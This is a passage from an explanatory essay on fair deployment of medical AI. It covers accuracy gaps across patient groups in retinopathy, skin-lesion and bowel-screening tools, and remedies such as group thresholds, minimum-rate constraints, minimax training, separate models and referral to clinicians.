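Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, study the real tool behind the retinopathy example that Muralidharan and colleagues tested against theories of justice. Savulescu is a co-author of this paper too. The tool, from Singapore, detects 97.1% of serious cases in Malay patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 100% in Chinese patients. The question is when a hospital may put utility, meaning the total gain in health, before equity. They answer that it may do so if a biased tool meets at least one of two conditions:

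- Using the tool reduces the influence of existing biases, even if overall inequality grows.
- The gain in health is significant and every group shares in it, even if unevenly.

Whether the tool meets the first condition depends on why Malay patients get so few referrals to specialists. If human graders were the only cause, they would have to be catching only about a third of serious cases in Malay patients and more than 90% in everyone else. Replacing them with the tool would then remove nearly all the gap. Muyskens and colleagues doubt this explanation because the graders see anonymous scans. If the cause is low attendance at screening, as Muralidharan and colleagues supposed, the tool slightly widens the gap.

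They rely more on the second condition, and compare the tool with graders who find only 90% of cases, as Muralidharan and colleagues did. But elsewhere they describe the tool and the graders as about equally sensitive. If that is right, Malay patients gain little extra detection, and the main argument for the tool is that it makes screening cheaper and faster. The tool also raises false alarms in 18% to 27% of healthy patients, depending on the group, compared with about 1% for graders, so human graders have to recheck its results.

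In the invented clinic, general deployment at 90/80 meets the second condition because both groups gain. Selective deployment at 90/75 doesn't, because group B gains nothing. Muyskens and colleagues think a tool is harder to justify when the disadvantaged group gets no benefit, though compensating that group could still make it permissible. Vandersluis and Savulescu say excluded patients are owed help, and on this view that help becomes part of the justification for selective deployment. If the clinic used some of the time the model saves on group A's scans to read group B's scans a second time, and found three more cancers, the result would be 90/78 and both groups would gain.

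Some people would still find it disrespectful to use a tool that works better for some patients than for others. Muyskens and colleagues answer that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are often less accurate on darker skin, so anyone who finds the retinopathy tool disrespectful would have to say the same of pulse oximeters. Critics of pulse oximeters may be willing to say so.

### Extra checks instead of exclusion

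England's health service has chosen an approach between general and selective deployment for DERM, an AI tool that assesses photographs of suspicious skin marks. When DERM classifies a mark as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist. NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), a draft by the body that advises the health service on treatments, noted that only about 3% of the data came from people with black or brown skin. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee at first recommended more research.

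Waiting would have had drawbacks. In 2023/24, doctors referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer within the 28-day standard. DERM could discharge about 30% of cases.

The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), lets hospitals use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. A health professional must also review the result for every patient with black or brown skin. Assessors estimated that such a review could raise the share of cancers found from 95% to about 98%. The patients for whom there is the least data therefore get an additional check, and everyone else keeps access to the tool. The downside is probably more unnecessary appointments. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge patients.

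DERM's manufacturer says that clinicians are also less accurate on darker skin and more often put these patients on slow waiting lists. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is true, clinicians are a weaker safeguard than supporters of selective deployment assume. Suppose the invented clinic's doctors found only 65 cancers in group B. A model that found 70 would then improve B's care, and excluding B would leave five more cancers undiagnosed.

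NICE also has some influence over the company's incentives. Under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), data on black and brown skin are essential for any later approval, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company falls behind. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

### What evidence would decide a case

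The most important comparison is between the tool and clinicians on patients from the group that might be excluded, but it is also the hardest to make because the group is usually small. *Fairness in AI for healthcare* notes that trials often include too few minority patients to give statistically firm results. If a tool finds 70% of cancers and clinicians find 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 people with cancer for the tool and another 1,250 for the clinicians to detect the difference. They would need fewer if both read the same scans, but probably still several hundred.

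DERM shows how long this can take. The company's recent data on people with black or brown skin included no missed cancers, but a tool that found all ten cancers in a test could still miss a quarter of them in general. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK, which suggests fewer than 200 cancers a year on England's urgent pathway. If DERM assessed one in ten of these, it would see about 60 in three years. Finding 57 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate from 86% to 98%.

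Data from everyday use can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI* (2026) tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs by comparing its results with reports from radiologists who had already seen them. A radiologist is more likely to find a subtle clot after the software has flagged it, and the software is then credited with a correct detection. To avoid this, a hospital could run the model on group B's scans without showing anyone the output, leave the diagnosis to clinicians, and compare the two later. The model would pose no risk to patients in B, and the developer would get the data it lacks.

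If the tool is better than clinicians for group B, the hospital should use it for everyone, with a warning about the accuracy gap. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that a biased model with clear warnings can still help, especially where doctors have no other decision support. If the tool is worse, the hospital needs to know whether it can reliably identify the patients to exclude, and whether those patients' clinicians are keeping their skills and have time to see them. A developer who asks everyone to wait should have to show that waiting will bring group B a better tool, and by when. Without such a plan, delay means that group A misses diagnoses and group B is no better off than under selective deployment.

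## How can the gap be closed without lowering anyone's performance?

Warnings, extra checks and staggered releases protect the patients a model works badly for, but they don't improve the model. To improve it, developers have to know why it does worse for those patients. Petersen and colleagues list the main causes and match each with a test and a remedy.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | How to test for it | Remedy |
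|---|---|---|
| Labels are wrong, or the sample is skewed | Have specialists check a sample; compare the labels with other signs of illness | Better labels, or a different outcome to predict |
| The same inputs mean different things in different groups | See whether balanced data or separate models help | Separate models, or an extra input that explains the difference |
| The model is too simple to fit both groups | See whether a more flexible model helps | A more flexible model |
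| The model is flexible but has seen too few patients from one group | Add patients and see whether the group's error keeps falling | More patients, or a less flexible model |
| The disease is harder to predict from the inputs in one group | Add patients and see whether the error stops falling | A new measurement, or a different prediction task |

Some of these remedies work against each other. A more flexible model helps if the old one was too simple, but it can make things worse if the developers have data on few patients from one group. No adjustment to the algorithm can make a disease easier to predict from the same inputs.

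Developers should check the labels first, because the other tests rely on them. *One Size Fits None* found that about 30% of the labels for patient urgency in a German emergency department's records were wrong.

The measure can also mislead. In the same paper, the researchers used AUPRC to test a model that predicts death in intensive care. AUPRC rewards a model for identifying the few patients who die without raising many false alarms. The model scored 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. But AUPRC tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. On AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common deaths are, the gap was much smaller, at 0.89 to 0.86. Using a significance test, the researchers confirmed a difference between White and Black patients but found none between men and women, although the AUPRC scores for men and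 women were 0.65 and 0.57.

If the gap is real, a developer can find out whether it comes from too little data or a harder task by adding patients and tracking the error. Suppose the invented clinic trained its model on 250 cancers from group B, and the model misses 20 of every 100 cancers in that group, compared with 10 in group A. After training on 500 cancers it misses 16, and after 1,000 it misses 14. Each doubling helps half as much as the one before, so the miss rate is approaching 12 per 100. More data of the same kind can therefore close eight of the ten points. The other two remain because group B's scans carry less information, and the clinic would need a different measurement to close them.

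Petersen and colleagues give two medical examples of tasks that are harder for one group. Abdominal ultrasound images are poorer in obese patients. Hormone changes matter for diagnosing many diseases in women, so a model without hormone measurements may predict those diseases less well in women than in men.

### A lower threshold for one group

The easiest remedy is usually to set a separate threshold for each group, because this doesn't require retraining the model. Lowering the threshold for one group finds more of its cancers but also causes more false alarms. Bowel cancer screening has tried this on a large scale, using a laboratory test instead of AI.

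The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures the blood in a stool sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. People above a threshold are offered a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in their stool than men with it do. *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program* (Ribbing Wilén and Blom, 2023) found median readings of 153 in women and 265 in men.

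Part of the reason is probably that more of women's cancers are in the upper part of the bowel, where readings were lower. *Sex and gender-oriented colorectal cancer screening* suggests other reasons, including women's slower digestion, which breaks down more of the blood, and men's greater use of drugs such as aspirin that make bleeding more likely.

Since 2015, the Stockholm–Gotland region has used a threshold of 40 for women and 80 for men. The table adds up Ribbing Wilén and Blom's figures for the first two rounds of screening. Cancers found within two years of a negative test count as missed.

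| | Women, threshold 40 | Men, threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 163,292 | 146,158 |
| Positive tests | 4,169 | 3,644 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 246 |
| Cancers missed by the test | 98 | 141 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 64% |
| Positive tests per cancer found | 20 | 15 |

The difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimate that with a threshold of 80 for everyone, sensitivity would have been significantly lower in women than in men. *Sex variation in colorectal cancer mortality* describes an earlier Swedish study in which 28 of 120 women with cancer had readings of 80 or less. If a threshold of 80 had missed 28 of the women's cancers in the first round, sensitivity in women would have dropped from 76% to about 58%, compared with 64% in men.

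The drawback is that women have more colonoscopies that find no cancer. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* shows how large the increase can be. Among 100,000 people, 700 of whom have cancer, a threshold of 120 finds 389 cancers and leads to 2,636 colonoscopies. A threshold of 8.5 finds 687 cancers and leads to 17,598 colonoscopies, or about 50 more colonoscopies for each extra cancer found. The extra colonoscopies also find 3,463 additional advanced growths that could become cancer.

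Lowering the threshold by a smaller amount adds fewer false alarms. Harlass, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing*, estimated the test's accuracy at thresholds from 10 to 50. At 50, it finds 59.5% of cancers in women in their sixties and 61.7% in men of that age. Lowering the women's threshold to 40 raises the share found in women to 62.7% and adds five false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. If 700 in every 100,000 women have cancer, that is about 22 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Dennison and colleagues' respondents would have refused that trade, and most of Boone and colleagues' would have accepted it.

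THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes judging a model by how much clinical value it gives each group once harms are counted. By that test, lowering the threshold to match the men's sensitivity is levelling up only if women gain more from the cancers found than they lose through the extra colonoscopies.

The gain in health from varying thresholds may be modest. Harlass and colleagues simulated yearly screening in the United States from age 45 to 75, with thresholds that varied by age and sex. Compared with no screening, using the usual threshold of 20 for everyone gained 86 to 122 years of healthy life per 1,000 people. At the same cost, varying the thresholds did better in only one of their two models, adding about one more year per 1,000. The choice of thresholds probably matters so little because, with yearly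 tests and a low threshold, a cancer missed one year has a good chance of being found the next. Sweden tests every two years and uses higher thresholds, so the gain there could be larger.

Separate thresholds also don't equalise every measure. In Stockholm, 10.9 cancers per 10,000 men were found between screening rounds after a negative result, compared with 6.7 per 10,000 women, because men get more bowel cancer. A single threshold of 80 would have made those rates similar. An auditor comparing missed cancers per person screened would therefore have preferred the single threshold, while one comparing sensitivity would have preferred separate ones.

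Men could also object to Stockholm's thresholds. Harlass and colleagues estimate that a man in his sixties with a reading between 40 and 50 is at least as likely to have cancer as a woman of the same age with the same reading, since the disease is about one and a half times as common in men. Stockholm offers only the woman a colonoscopy. The programme hasn't levelled the man down, because it hasn't made his care worse to achieve equality. But his complaint is fair, and the remedy is to lower the threshold for men too, if the region can provide enough colonoscopies.

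Many screening programmes don't have enough colonoscopy capacity. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* reported in 2025 that England used a threshold of 120 for both sexes, which officials chose partly because capacity was limited. The article considers raising the men's threshold to equalise results between the sexes without extra colonoscopies, and rejects this as unethical. It recommends lower thresholds where a model underdiagnoses a group, the follow-up test is fairly safe, and a person checks each case before anything risky happens. Colonoscopy is a reasonably good fit. In a trial the article cites, about 12,000 people had one, and none died or suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days.

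### Setting a floor for every group

A developer can also write the aim of levelling up into the fairness constraint. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a "minimum rate constraint", which requires every group to reach some level and doesn't require the groups to be equal. The developer looks for the most accurate model for which

rate for group *g* ≥ *r*, for every group *g*

where the rate might be sensitivity and *r* is the floor. A parity constraint rewards a model for lowering group A's sensitivity, because that narrows the gap. A floor gives no such reward.

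Their worked example uses census records to predict who has a high income. They adjust a separate threshold for each group, discard every version of the model that another version beats on both accuracy and fairness, and compare the rest. Without a constraint, the model makes far fewer positive predictions for women than for men. A standard parity constraint raises the women's rate and lowers the men's until the two are equal, which also makes the model less accurate for men.

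If the minimum rate for both groups is set at the level where the two rates met, the women's rate rises by the same amount as under parity, the men's stays where it was, and overall accuracy is higher than under parity. Setting the minimum at the men's original rate makes the two rates equal without changing the men's results, but lowers overall accuracy more. Raising the minimum further raises both groups' rates together. The researchers measured these results on the same data they used to choose the thresholds, and they note that new data would add noise.

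If the invented clinic has spare appointments, a floor of 85 cancers found in each group results in 90 found in group A and 85 in group B, and a floor of 90 results in 90 in each. If all the appointments are taken, a floor of 85 results in 85 in each group, because the clinic can reach it in group B only by moving appointments from group A. A floor therefore permits lowering one group's performance to raise the other's, but rules out pure levelling down, in which one group loses and nobody gains, as Mittelstadt and colleagues intend.

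Somebody has to choose the floor, because the method doesn't set it. Any model can reach a floor on sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone, so a clinic also needs a floor on specificity, and there may be no model that meets both. That result is useful because it shows that the tool isn't good enough for group B. The floor also has to hold for patients the model hasn't seen, since a large network that has memorised its training data meets any floor on that data but can still miss many cancers in new patients.

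### Training for the worst-served group

Minimax training removes the need to choose a floor. It looks for the model *h* that minimises the largest error in any group:

minimise over *h* the maximum over *g* of *R*_g(*h*)

where *R*_g(*h*) is the model's error in group *g*. In practice, the developer trains a model, finds the group with the highest error, gives that group's patients more weight, and trains again until the highest error stops falling. If the search succeeds, no other model of the same type does better for its worst-served group.

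That guarantee doesn't protect group A. Suppose the clinic can choose between a model that finds 90 cancers in A and 80 in B, and one that finds 82 in A and 81 in B. Under minimax, the clinic must choose the second, missing eight more cancers in A to find one more in B. This is a linked trade if no model of that type can find 81 in B without finding fewer in A, but few people would think it a good one. Minimax also ranks a model that finds 90 in A and 80 in B equal to one that finds 80 in both, because the worst-served group does equally well. To avoid pure levelling down, developers need a second rule that breaks ties in favour of the other group.

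The losses are likely to be worst when the disease is harder to predict in group B. The method keeps adding weight to patients from whom the model can't learn much more, and so gives less and less weight to everyone else. Developers could prevent this by also requiring that no group do worse than under ordinary training. In Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, methods of this kind did no better for the worst-served group than balancing the data.

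### Separate models for each group

If the same scan means different things in two groups, one solution is to train a separate model for each. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, set two conditions for doing this, neither of which requires equal results across groups. Each group should do at least as well with its own model as with a single model that ignores group membership, and no group should do better with another group's model than with its own.

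An invented example shows how a clinic would check them. All three models have the same false-alarm rate.

| Model | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 90 | 80 |
| Trained on A only | 91 | 76 |
| Trained on B only | 82 | 84 |

If each group uses its own model, the result is 91/84. Both groups do better than with the shared model, and neither would want to swap. But if the clinic has so few patients from B that the model trained on them finds only 77 cancers, B would do better with the shared model and should keep it.

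As Petersen and colleagues point out, splitting the data leaves each model with fewer patients to learn from, so its predictions are noisier. Splitting also makes it harder to check that no group's performance has dropped. If the clinic tests a model on 100 people with cancer from group B and it finds 80 of the cancers, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A difference of four cancers between two models could be due to chance, and a clinic that picked the model with the higher score might give B the worse one.

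The clinic also has to know each patient's group and be willing to use that information. Few people object to using sex in bowel screening, but using race is much more contested, as the kidney and lung equations showed. Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, share the objection that race is a social category, and add that storing sensitive traits makes it easier to identify patients from their data, which could expose them to discrimination. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* accepts the objection but defends adjusting for race when the adjustment improves care for people the health system has served badly.

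### Passing difficult cases to clinicians

Clinicians can also take over the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, whichever group the patients come from. Clinics can use low confidence to decide which patients to withhold a tool from, but they can also use it to improve care for everyone. Suppose that in the invented programme the model has low confidence for a fifth of the people in each group, including 15 of group A's cancers and 25 of group B's. The model alone would find 8 of the 15 and 10 of the 25, while clinicians would find 11 and 18. The total number of cancers found would rise from 90 to 93 in group A and from 80 to 88 in group B, without anyone having to record patients' groups.

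Nobody loses accuracy as long as clinicians are at least as accurate as the model on the cases they receive. But they have to assess 4,000 people, and if that leaves them less time for other patients, the gain is again tied to a loss for someone else.

Whether handing a case to a clinician helps also depends on why the model is unsure. If its training data included too few similar patients, an experienced clinician may do much better. If the scan itself shows very little, a clinician looking at the same scan will struggle too, and handing over the case helps only if the clinician can examine the patient or order another test. Petersen and colleagues mention methods that pick out the patients an expensive extra test would help most, so that a hospital needn't give it to a whole group.

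A model can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar patients and never hand them over to a clinician. *One Size Fits None* therefore recommends something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, which would list the model's accuracy for each group, describe its training data, and warn clinicians about groups with few patients. Clinicians would then know when to doubt a confident answer.

### When more data helps

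Collecting more data is the standard advice, but hospitals usually can't get more of exactly the data they need, so they borrow from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of this. For each of 12 American hospitals in a database of intensive-care records, they trained models on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals and measured how much accuracy changed for each racial group. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of extra data.

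| Extra data | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median choice | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Adding data from other sources was about as likely to do serious harm as serious good. At one hospital, every source of extra data raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly every source lowered it for patients in other groups. Even adding more patients from the same hospital sometimes made a group's results worse.

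Tan and colleagues found that extra data tended to raise accuracy, especially for the smaller groups, when it brought the share of patients a model flags closer to the share who have the outcome. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Adding data with a larger share of the target group didn't reliably help that group, and neither did adding more of its members or picking the hospital whose patients were most similar.

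To use this rule, a hospital needs accurate outcome data for enough of its own patients in the group, which it may not have. The rule also sets only an upper limit on accuracy. A model that predicts death for the right number of patients can still predict it for the wrong ones.

The researchers conclude that choosing data carefully works best when combined with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's risk estimates to match observed outcomes. Their figures support this for White patients, for whom recalibration turned even the worst choice of data into a gain of 1.2 points. For Black patients it made the worst choice worse, with a loss of 5.9 points, and for other patients the worst loss grew from 3.4 points to 13. The recalibration used only 200 patients at a time, so it probably included very few from the smaller groups.

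Small samples affect results throughout the study. At one hospital, fewer than 2% of patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by 14 points. Some of the harm and benefit in the table is therefore noise. A hospital that adds data and sees a small group's results improve should check again on new patients before relying on the improvement.

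Improving the quality of training data can help more than adding to it. Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which retraining skin-disease models on additional images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly narrowed the gap between skin colours. In their own work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some men in the training data with women slightly improved results for both sexes, possibly because the women's scans showed the disease more clearly and the model learned more from each of them.

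### Should the aim be accuracy or equality?

Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence in medical diagnostics* that developers should make a diagnostic tool as accurate as possible for each group, using traits such as race or sex where that helps, instead of aiming for parity. Developers who follow this advice never level down, because making a model worse for one group takes them further from the goal.

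This advice can leave large gaps. Suppose group B's scans carry so little information that the best possible model finds 60 of every 100 cancers there and 90 of every 100 in group A. Developers who use that model have done all that Sabuncu and colleagues ask, but B's patients with cancer are still four times as likely as A's to have it missed. Parity wouldn't help them, since the only way to equalise the groups with the same scans and the same false-alarm rates is to miss 30 more of every 100 cancers in A.

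But the reply does show that "as accurate as possible" needs a limit. If it means as accurate as today's data allow, developers can stop once the model is trained. If it means what could be achieved with scans, blood tests and studies that nobody has paid for yet, it demands a lot, and a gap of 30 points is a good reason to start with group B. Petersen and colleagues argue that none of the causes they describe makes a gap permanent, though closing one may take new measurements or changes in clinical practice.

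Tan and Benos object instead that Sabuncu and colleagues don't explain how to divide patients into groups, and that a broad group can hide people for whom a model does much worse than the group's average. In the intensive-care model that *One Size Fits None* tested, AUPRC was 0.45 for Black patients but 0.36 for Black women. Dividing patients more finely would reveal such differences, but would leave fewer people in each group to train and test on. If the clinic's 100 test patients with cancer in group B were half men and half women, the margin of error for each sex would be about 11 points either way. Smaller groups make the highest accuracy for each group harder to reach and verify, but this isn't a reason to prefer parity, which needs the same groups and measurements.

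The difference between maximising each group's accuracy and making the groups equal is clearest when money is limited. Suppose a hospital can pay for one new study, which would help it find either four more cancers a year in group A or three more in group B, depending on which group it studies. Either choice raises one group's accuracy without lowering the other's, so the advice to maximise accuracy in each group doesn't favour either. Finding the most cancers favours A, while giving priority to worse-off patients favours B, as does wanting the groups to be equal. Someone who cares about equality can therefore choose B without making anyone's screening worse.
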